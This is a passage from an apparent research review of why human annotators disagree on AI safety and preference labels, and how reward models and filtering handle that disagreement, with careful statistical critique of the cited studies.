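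It then adds up Y(s) for all scores and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 for a five-point scale from 0 to 4.

When the trained annotators' labels were the reference, groups of Latinx and East Asian annotators had the lowest ordering scores, but they discriminated between items about as well as the other groups. Mishra and colleagues conclude that these groups share the guidelines' broad distinctions but order finer steps in severity differently.

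A difference in cut-off could produce the same result. Suppose a group ranks all images exactly as the trained annotators do. If the trained annotators call an image unsafe whenever the group scores it 3 or 4, and only then, both measures equal 1. If the group is stricter, and the trained annotators call unsafe only the images it scores 4, discrimination is still 1 but ordering falls to 4/6, or 0.67. A group with a low ordering score might therefore rank images the same way as the trained annotators and only place the points of the scale elsewhere.

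The choice of reference also affects the scores. Black annotators had the lowest scores on both measures when the rest of the crowd supplied the reference labels, but not when trained annotators did. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement does. They warn developers not to use the measures to exclude groups, and say that such statistics can't explain why groups differ.

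### The line between hateful and offensive

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training portion. In the test portion, 42.6% of the disputed posts had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive", so all three workers found the post objectionable but disagreed about how bad it was.

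Muhumuza and colleagues attribute this mainly to different thresholds for hate. They note that disagreement was most common for posts whose majority label was "offensive" (67.9%), compared with 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts. However, "offensive" is the middle category, so it borders both of the others. If annotators mistook posts for each neighbouring category equally often, the middle category would also have the most disagreement.

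The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. For each pair of annotators, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. This overlap averaged 0.586 among pairs who chose different labels on these posts, about the same as the 0.568 for pairs who agreed. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. These results make it unlikely that most of the annotators who disagreed were reading carelessly. They may have used different criteria, since one person may judge a slur by the speaker's intent and another by its target. They may also have been wavering, because someone who couldn't decide might highlight the same words whichever label they picked.

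Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to distinguish differences in annotators' thresholds from noise. A 2–1 vote could just mean that one person misread the post.

They also trained a classifier on the majority labels. It matched the label on 80% of the posts that annotators agreed about but on only 58% of the disputed ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable. Suppose 60% of a large population would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. If three people drawn from that population split 2–1, the majority would say "hateful" 60% of the time. Even a classifier that always gave the population's preferred answer would match the majority label in only 60% of those splits.

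The classifier's confidence is more worrying. When it assigned the wrong label to a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%, although at most one of the three annotators had chosen that label. A model that averaged separate outputs for each annotator had an average confidence of 50% on its errors but was slightly less accurate on disputed posts. These figures cover only errors, and even a well-calibrated classifier is sometimes confident and wrong, so a fuller test would compare confidence with accuracy on all the disputed posts.

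Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the separate categories with a scale from 1 to 5, and predict that annotators would then disagree less at the boundary. But a finer scale doesn't guarantee agreement. The DIVE annotators already used a five-point scale, and their reliability was only 0.24, though this was a hard test because Rastogi and colleagues had chosen disputed images.

### Psychiatrists with different clinical frameworks

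Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented users with mental health problems. After a 90-minute session in which they practised with the rating scales and discussed their differences, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

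The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's rating ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. Jafari and colleagues used the "absolute agreement" version, so part of the low reliability comes from some psychiatrists being stricter than others. Disagreement was greatest on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores differed from the median of the three by about 0.6 points on average. It was lowest, but still substantial, on responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, at 0.46 points.

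The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response was clear enough about the chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, including 96% of those that psychiatrist A gave a 4. The two were applying different criteria. C explained in an interview that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. From the scores alone, this would look like a large difference in cut-off.

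Jafari and colleagues describe three raters' frameworks for judging chatbot responses. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would encourage the user to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make the user close the chat. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know. All three positions are defensible in psychiatric practice, and an average of the three scores represents none of them.

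Jafari and colleagues describe C as consistently strict, partly because C gave the highest scores for potential harm. This supporting argument is less secure because they also say that 5 was the best score on every factor. If that was true of the harm factors too, C was the most lenient psychiatrist about harm and the strictest about disclaimers, which would be further evidence that the psychiatrists used different criteria.

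The interviews give reasons that the ratings alone can't, but those reasons may be inaccurate. The interviews took place after the psychiatrists had finished rating, and Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The psychiatrists also rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have rated the same response differently a second time.

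### Simple rules fitted to each annotator

Oesterling and colleagues developed Annotator Policy Models to infer each annotator's criteria from their labels, without asking for explanations. They built the first version in three steps.

1. The language model GPT-4o listed words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a large safety dataset. The team merged similar entries and was left with 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition".
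2. A text-comparison model marked which concepts each text contained, about ten on average. The concepts describe what a text mentions and leave open whether the mention is harmful.
3. The team fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. It assumes that a text is safe unless some concept counts against it.

The simple model takes one of two forms. The first gives each concept a weight:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + Σ w_k c_k), with every w_k at least 0

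Here c_k is 1 if the text contains concept k and 0 if it doesn't. The second form is a list of rules. Under one annotator's rules, a text was unsafe if it mentioned weaponry, or explosives, or types of drugs together with an exchange of goods.

The team first tested the method on five language models that acted as annotators. The paper's summary gives an accuracy above 80%, but the fitted models reproduced 71% to 83% of the language models' labels on BeaverTails and 74% to 80% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the annotators had called unsafe. Accuracy reached about 90% only for BeaverTails's own human labels, which don't represent one individual's judgement.

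The team ran two further tests of whether the method finds the right reasons. In the first, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. In the second, they edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a fitted model relied on. In most cases the annotator then changed its label, as the fitted model predicted. But some edits only added a disclaimer, so a changed label didn't always show that the concept had been removed.

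For human annotators, Oesterling and colleagues turned to DICES-350. They wrote a new list of 54 concepts, which included the behaviour of the user and the chatbot, such as "model: changing the subject". To find misread tasks and unclear policy, they compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. To find differing values, they fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group and compared the groups with each other. They give examples of all three:

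- **Misread task.** Some annotators labelled the whole conversation and not just the chatbot's last response, so an abusive user was enough to make it unsafe.
- **Unclear policy.** Some annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts considered these responses safe, but the policy didn't settle either case.
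- **Differing values.** A user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later talked kindly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject. Annotators from the millennial generation tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

Oesterling and colleagues warn that unclear policy and differing values blur into each other. Their example is a policy that requires a chatbot to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes this wording precise has to decide whose understanding of these values should count.

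The same difficulty affects their other categories. An annotator who flags a mild reply to an abusive user may have judged the wrong part of the conversation or may think such a user deserves a firm refusal, and the labels would be the same either way. The flat-Earth example could also be a case of unclear policy, since it again depends on whether changing the subject is good enough. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show which annotators disagree on what, but not why.

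The rule lists can also make a difference in cut-off look like a difference in criteria. Suppose two annotators rank texts by how many of two warning signs each text contains. The stricter one labels a text unsafe if it contains either sign, and the other requires both. Their rule lists would differ even though they rank texts identically. The weighted form handles this better because they could have the same weights and differ only in b.

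The examples may also include annotators who had been removed for poor work. Oesterling and colleagues count 123 annotators in DICES-350, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. If the analysis included those 19, some of the apparent misreadings may have come from people who weren't paying attention.

### Dividing the disagreement among its causes

None of these studies measures what share of disagreement comes from cut-offs, criteria, unclear rules or error. The difficulty is clearer if we break one person's rating of one item into four parts:

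rating = item's average + person's general strictness + person's particular reaction to this item + momentary error

If everyone rates every item once, researchers can estimate the first two parts well, but they can estimate only the combined size of the last two. When many people share an unusual reaction to many items, a mixture model like Verheyen and Storms's can identify them as a group with its own criteria. If only one person holds an unusual view, researchers can't distinguish it from error.

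General strictness is therefore the easiest cause to measure, and we have good evidence that annotators differ in it. But it may not be the main cause, because a person with demanding criteria, like psychiatrist C, also gives low scores to almost everything. The evidence for differences in criteria comes mostly from particular cases, such as C's rule about disclaimers and the comment about the Catholic Church. These cases are convincing, but they don't show how common such differences are. Misread tasks and unclear policies are plausible causes of some disagreement in DICES, but Oesterling and colleagues give examples of them without counts.

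Researchers could learn more from the existing data. In DICES-350 and PluriHarms, every annotator judged every item, which is what a mixture model needs, but none of these studies fitted one. Researchers have since reanalysed PluriHarms to look for inconsistent annotators. Other questions need new experiments. To measure error, researchers would have to show people the same item twice. To measure the effect of unclear rules, they could give a random half of the annotators a more precise policy and see how much less they disagree. Even then, as Aroyo and Welty warned, annotators might only be following a rule they didn't believe in, so researchers would also have to ask for their own views before showing them the policy.

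## Disagreement in preference datasets

Annotators who only pick the better of two responses don't need to set a cut-off, so differences in strictness should not affect their choices when they judge both responses on the same scale. They still often disagree. Preference data can therefore reveal causes of disagreement other than strictness, but only if several people judge the same pair and the developer keeps their individual votes.

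### Early agreement rates

Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The test covered about 320 comparisons, and the team suspected an unlucky sample because its preference model was also several points less accurate on these comparisons than on the full test set.

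OpenAI's agreement rates were higher, at 72.6% for the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% for a second group who had not taken the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on choices from four fifths of the contractors at a time. These models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, so most of what the models learned applied to both groups.

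An agreement rate can't show whether annotators disagree a little about everything or a lot about some things. A rate of 72.6% would arise if annotators split about 84 to 16 on every comparison, or if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated votes on the same comparison.

### Several votes per pair

MultiPref contains 10,461 response pairs, each with four votes from a pool of 227 annotators, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Annotators could declare a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better.

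The three HelpSteer datasets used here come from Nvidia. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people then compared the two responses to each prompt directly, choosing from six options that ranged from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same options for the 40,476 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and recruited over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions.

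The table gives weighted kappas, which penalise each disagreement by the square of its size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated the MultiPref figure in *Diverging Preferences*.

| Judgement | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, preference | 0.268 | – |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness score | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | 0.890 |

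The high values in the last column are largely due to filtering. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three votes closest to each other and discarded the rest. They then dropped the 10% of pairs whose remaining votes were more than two points apart, which raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Finally, they dropped the 22% of samples whose average vote rounded to zero.

Keeping only the three closest votes would create agreement even where none existed. Suppose five annotators each choose between two responses by tossing a coin. At least three must choose the same response, so the three closest votes always agree. The effect on the real data was weaker, because many pairs had only three or four votes and the scale had six options.

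Some of the improvement in annotator agreement in HelpSteer2 was probably real, because Wang and colleagues clarified during the project how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as unclear instructions from the user. But they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations, including those of people who consistently disagreed with others. They acknowledged that some differences came from subjectivity or personal preference. A reward model trained on the result ranked first on a public benchmark, but the benchmark has one correct choice for every pair, so it can't show what the filtering removed.

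### Ten sources of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those Nvidia had filtered out. They called a pair of responses diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they inferred preferences from the helpfulness scores, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

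These shares don't show that people want different things. If every pair had a clearly better response and each of four annotators independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would have a split vote. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of diverging pairs to find out what might have divided the annotators. They developed a list of ten sources of disagreement from 100 pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each.

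The ten sources fall into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. A pair can have several sources of disagreement, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column is an added interpretation, not part of the taxonomy.

| Class and source | MultiPref / HelpSteer2 | Example | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: underspecification | 20% / 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other displays a command prompt | Underspecified prompt |
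| Style: verbosity | 38% / 44% | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | Cut-off difference |
| Style: format | 20% / 32% | Two comparisons of regional hot pots, one organised by feature and the other by region | Criteria difference |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% / 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | Criteria difference |
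| Style: complexity | 10% / 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that assume different amounts of physics | Cut-off difference |
| Refusal: safety | 16% / 0% | Asked about acceptable physical discipline for pets, one response rejects the idea and the other lists methods | Cut-off difference |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% / 4% | Given a sum in garbled spelling, one response gives up and the other attempts it | Cut-off difference |
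| Refusal: comply or refuse | 5% / 4% | One response helps to design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other declines | Cut-off difference |
| Refusal: two kinds of refusal | 20% / 0% | Asked why Latinos are privileged, one response discusses privilege in general and the other corrects the user | Criteria difference |
| Errors | 14% / 24% | Asked for an algorithm, each response names a different unsuitable one | Error |

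Cut-off differences cancel in comparisons only if everyone agrees that more of a quality is better, or that more is worse. Most people want neither the longest answer nor the shortest, so annotators who agree about which answer is longer can still choose differently because they disagree about how long is too long. Suppose each annotator prefers the response closer to their own ideal length. The two answers about the necklace are 53 and 356 words long, so annotators whose ideal is above the midpoint, about 205 words, will choose the long one, and everyone else will choose the short one.

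Similarly, annotators could rank requests identically by danger and still disagree about whether a request is dangerous enough that refusing is the better response. This disagreement should shrink if a developer asks "Which response is more harmful?" instead of "Which is better?" Several rows could also fit another type, though. For example, an annotator who prefers the response that helps with the game may have a high cut-off for danger, or may care more about creativity.

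Zhang and colleagues conclude that personal preferences and different readings of the prompt affect more than 75% of the disagreements, and that standard methods wrongly treat dissent as noise. Their evidence is suggestive. They inferred the sources of disagreement from the text of the responses, without asking the annotators for their reasons. They also analyzed only pairs on which annotators diverged. Two responses nearly always differ in length, even when everyone prefers the same one, so a difference in length doesn't show why annotators disagreed. The three readers agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Some annotators may simply have been wavering. Repeating comparisons or swapping the order of the responses could reveal this.

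The shares also depend on the prompts. Disagreement over safety accounted for 16% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. It accounted for none of the sampled pairs in HelpSteer2, whose prompts came mainly from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favors one response less strongly when people disagree. They trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to the response they scored higher in MultiPref's test pairs, where 0.5 means no preference.

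| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Diverging | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Diverging, with strong votes on both sides | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The models were less decisive about ties, so they had learned something about when two responses are equally good. But they were as decisive about diverging pairs as about pairs with no opposition, and slightly more decisive when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. On HelpSteer2, however, they were a little less decisive about diverging pairs (0.722 against 0.751 with majority labels).

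Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence on all pairs without separating contested pairs from the others. The loss rewards a model for matching the share of votes on each pair, but on a new pair the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree. These models didn't learn to do that from roughly ten thousand examples.

A second test used the size of the score gap to identify diverging pairs. It measured how often a random diverging pair had a smaller gap than a random pair on which people agreed, so guessing would give 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' models that gave one score per response got between 0.44 and 0.49. A model with a variance term reached 0.615 on MultiPref and predicted preferences just as accurately. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a single-score model can express disagreement only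 by shrinking the gap, which makes a contested pair look like a near-tie.

Language models used as judges were similarly decisive. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and in 73.1% of the pairs with no opposition. Where people had disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, it favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who replaced annotators with this judge would therefore lose the record of their disagreement and shift the labels in these contested cases towards compliance.

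### Who disagrees over what

MultiPref and HelpSteer can show that annotators disagree about a pair of responses, but they contain little information about the annotators themselves. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries and linked their ratings to details of their backgrounds and views. The participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. They chose the topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about issues that divide their community.

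Up to four models responded to each opening message. Participants rated each response with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the number. Participants had no guidelines on what made a response good.

In a survey before the conversations, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, rating this 54 on average with a standard deviation of 26. This suggests a criteria difference, because they weighted the same feature very differently. However, participants' survey ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response.

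Background had some influence on what people talked about. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested links between background and topic, and found that 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Even so, people from different backgrounds often asked similar questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's ratings still differed when the question was the same.

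Model rankings also changed with the participants and the topic. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, another rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a third did well on controversial topics but poorly in open conversation. Some of the regional changes may be noise, because random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings of the leading models.

In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, usually against three others. A loss doesn't mean that the participant disliked the model, which may have written a weaker response than usual or lost by a point. PRISM is also poorly suited to measuring disagreement about particular responses. Most participants wrote different messages and so rated different responses, and two people who like a response equally may score it 70 and 85.

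### What a forced choice hides

A slider records when an annotator finds two responses equally good, but HelpSteer2-Preference had no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look closely at small differences. There is some evidence that this works, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, although this figure excludes outlying votes.

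The drawback is that annotators with no preference still have to vote. In a length-filtered version of MultiPref that Kaufmann and colleagues used, 26% of the annotations were ties. If four indifferent annotators had to choose and picked at random, they would split seven times out of eight, and the developer would see disagreement where none of them had a preference.

A two-way choice also doesn't show how strong a preference is. In an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, but we can't tell which preference is stronger. Asking annotators to rate strength helps, but they can use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor mostly rated a response "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to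 give stronger judgements, or that the second group's non-English prompts may have been easier. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid comparing strength across people who may use different standards. If they infer strength from response times, for instance, they can rank each annotator's answers separately, so that a slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences.

The choice also doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. In the lock example, the one annotator who preferred answer B might also have found A acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in Malaysia, where they expected people to judge responses from several cultural and historical perspectives. For example, a question about the year of independence could refer to Malaya's independence in 1957 or Malaysia's formation in 1963.

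In one study, a language model wrote prompts on topics taken from Malaysian online discussions, and three language models answered each prompt. There were 20 participants, with three assigned to each of the 107 prompts in the final analysis. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a reason, and they could accept all three responses or none. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. For those prompts, a developer who kept only the most widely accepted response would discard at least one other that most participants also accepted.

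That headline figure mainly reflects how often participants accepted responses, and it is weaker evidence of shared views than the paper's title suggests. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two responses with majority support. Under a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had at least two responses that all three participants accepted, only slightly more than the 18% expected from random acceptance.

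Their individual choices are more informative. A participant who judged three responses implicitly judged three pairs. The published counts imply that participants accepted both responses in 41% of these pairs, only one in 48% and neither in 11%. A forced choice would have produced a winner in every pair, even though participants accepted both responses or neither in about half of them.

Chua and colleagues' study shows that a split preference vote isn't enough to establish a conflict. In a conflict, each side would reject the response the other prefers. If everyone accepts both responses, the developer could use either without giving anyone an answer they object to. Chua and colleagues didn't ask participants which response they preferred, so they didn't test whether people who prefer different responses find both acceptable.

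The cut-off problem also applies to "acceptable". The most selective participant accepted an average of 1.33 of the three responses and the most lenient accepted 2.69, so some pairs might look like conflicts only because one person has a higher standard. To separate differences in strictness from differences in preference, a developer could have each annotator choose the better response, with a tie allowed, and then mark each response as acceptable or not. If two annotators each accepted only the response that the other rejected, strictness alone couldn't explain it, because if they ranked the responses the same way, the stricter annotator would never accept a response that the more lenient one rejected.

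## Experiments on whether annotators are consistent with themselves

Developers who keep dissenting votes assume that the votes reflect stable differences between annotators. If an annotator would have voted the other way an hour later, a model trained to predict that person's labels is partly fitting random variation. Developers seldom ask an annotator the same question twice, so most datasets can't be used to check how consistent each annotator is.

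### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues borrow from survey research to sort annotators' responses into four types. The examples in the table come from PRISM's 1-to-100 ratings.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
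| Constructed preference | The annotator builds a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task or the response | A chatbot repeated the user's question word for word and got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
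| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may not be settled | A chatbot agreed with a user's verdict on people who lead insurrections and got 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

The examples come from 44 cases in which one person scored identical responses at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These shares don't show how often annotators lack a view, because the 44 cases exclude repeated responses that got similar scores. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. But participants often rated several models' replies side by side, and a plain greeting may have scored badly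 next to a livelier one.

The paper's overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unreliable. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) have a gap of at least 15 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) do. Many of these pairs don't test consistency, because a consistent person can like one answer to a question and dislike another. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses.

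In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's harm ratings for similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
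| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The first two rows fit a graded concept, since people's ratings varied little on a clearly harmless request and much more on one in the middle of the scale. Annotators as a group rated one of the reactor prompts 15 points higher than the other, which suggests that they saw a difference in meaning. But a shared difference of 15 points can't explain why one annotator rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0.

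### A filter that may remove careful annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. For this analysis they used a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as privacy and self-harm. The researchers then calculated, for each annotator and each theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts,

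inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of ratings drawn at random from all of that person's ratings

They take a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But the prompts within a theme are different requests, some much more dangerous than others.

Suppose two annotators each rate five prompts about weapons and five about privacy. The first reacts only to the theme and rates every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10. The second rates each prompt by how much danger it poses, giving the five prompts in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first annotator's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 1.1, so the filter would remove the second, even though each might repeat their own ratings exactly if they did the task again.

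This could also explain why annotators with low ratios gave higher harm ratings (the correlation was −.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. But people who react to the topic would also have low ratios and would give high harm ratings even to mild requests about alarming subjects. The filter may therefore remove people who judge a graded concept sensibly, and the published analysis can't rule this out.

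The headline figure of 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated majority votes among five annotators. The majority label differed from the one drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, the filter changed 11% of the labels, and the reported 18.6% is close to the two counts added together (28 of 150). Removing a random half of the annotators might also have changed some labels, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

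### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original choice blindness experiment, in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and caught only 13% of the swaps.

Wu recruited 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's preference data. After each of ten comparisons, a page showed the worker the response they had supposedly chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Four of the ten pages showed the rejected response instead. Workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs.

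In 42 cases, the justification described the swapped response. One worker chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the swapped response as specific and accurate, although it said Lucifer was a planet. In 69 cases, the justification still matched the worker's original choice, and in 71, it was too vague to match either.

The 91% doesn't measure how often labels are unstable, because an ordinary pipeline stores the original choice and Wu never asked anyone to compare the same pair again. The workers also had to rely on memory, because the page showed only one response. Some may have noticed the swap and carried on, since nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

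The experiment is better evidence about annotators' explanations. Some of Wu's workers readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made, so asking annotators for reasons may not show a developer whether their labels express real views.

Language models weren't reliably better. Wu told 15 of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, that they had chosen the other response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead urged the models to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91%.

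### Reversed labels in training

Wu also measured how much unreliable labels harm a reward model. Wu reversed some of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's training data, trained two reward models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered comparisons. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Training labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
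|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy counts only how often the model gives the annotators' choice the higher score. It can stay nearly the same while the two scores move closer together, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the change. The average gap between the scores had halved in the smaller model by the time 16% of the labels were wrong, and in the larger model by the time 33% were.

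Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the gap between their scores. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the widest gaps changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of test pairs, while reversing those with the narrowest gaps changed it on 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. (The small falls in accuracy come from the random reversals, not from this test.) If annotators are least consistent on close pairs, their inconsistency could do more harm than its overall rate suggests.

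There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Wu reversed all of the labels on close pairs, but an annotator who can't decide between two responses picks each about half the time, which would reverse only about half of those labels. The experiment therefore imitates a systematic bias more than indecision. The result is also surprising given the usual loss function, whose slope determines how strongly a comparison changes the model's scores. If the model scores two responses equally, the slope is 0.5 whichever label the pair has. If it scores the better response 3 points higher and the label is reversed, the slope is 0.95. Reversed labels on clear pairs should therefore change the scores more, at least at first, so the finding needs replication.

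### Categories that widen as cases become rarer

Annotators can also drift in a shared direction. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout, while for the others that share fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. The students who saw fewer blue dots began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Their answers changed mostly for dots in the middle of the range and hardly at all for clearly blue or clearly purple ones.

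Six more studies, with 22 to 91 students each, varied the design. The category still widened when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer or offered $10 to the five most consistent students. The category narrowed when blue dots became more common. The effect also appeared when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening.

The last study is the closest to safety labelling. Eighty-four students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which other people had rated for how ethical they were. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching.

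Levari and colleagues measured the effect as the change over time in the link between an item's position on the scale and students' answers, compared with the stable group. The coefficient was 12.5 for the first dot study (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 16.1), 5.1 for proposals (3.1 to 7.1) and 4.8 for faces. These coefficients are in log-odds, so they can't be read directly as a number of extra rejections.

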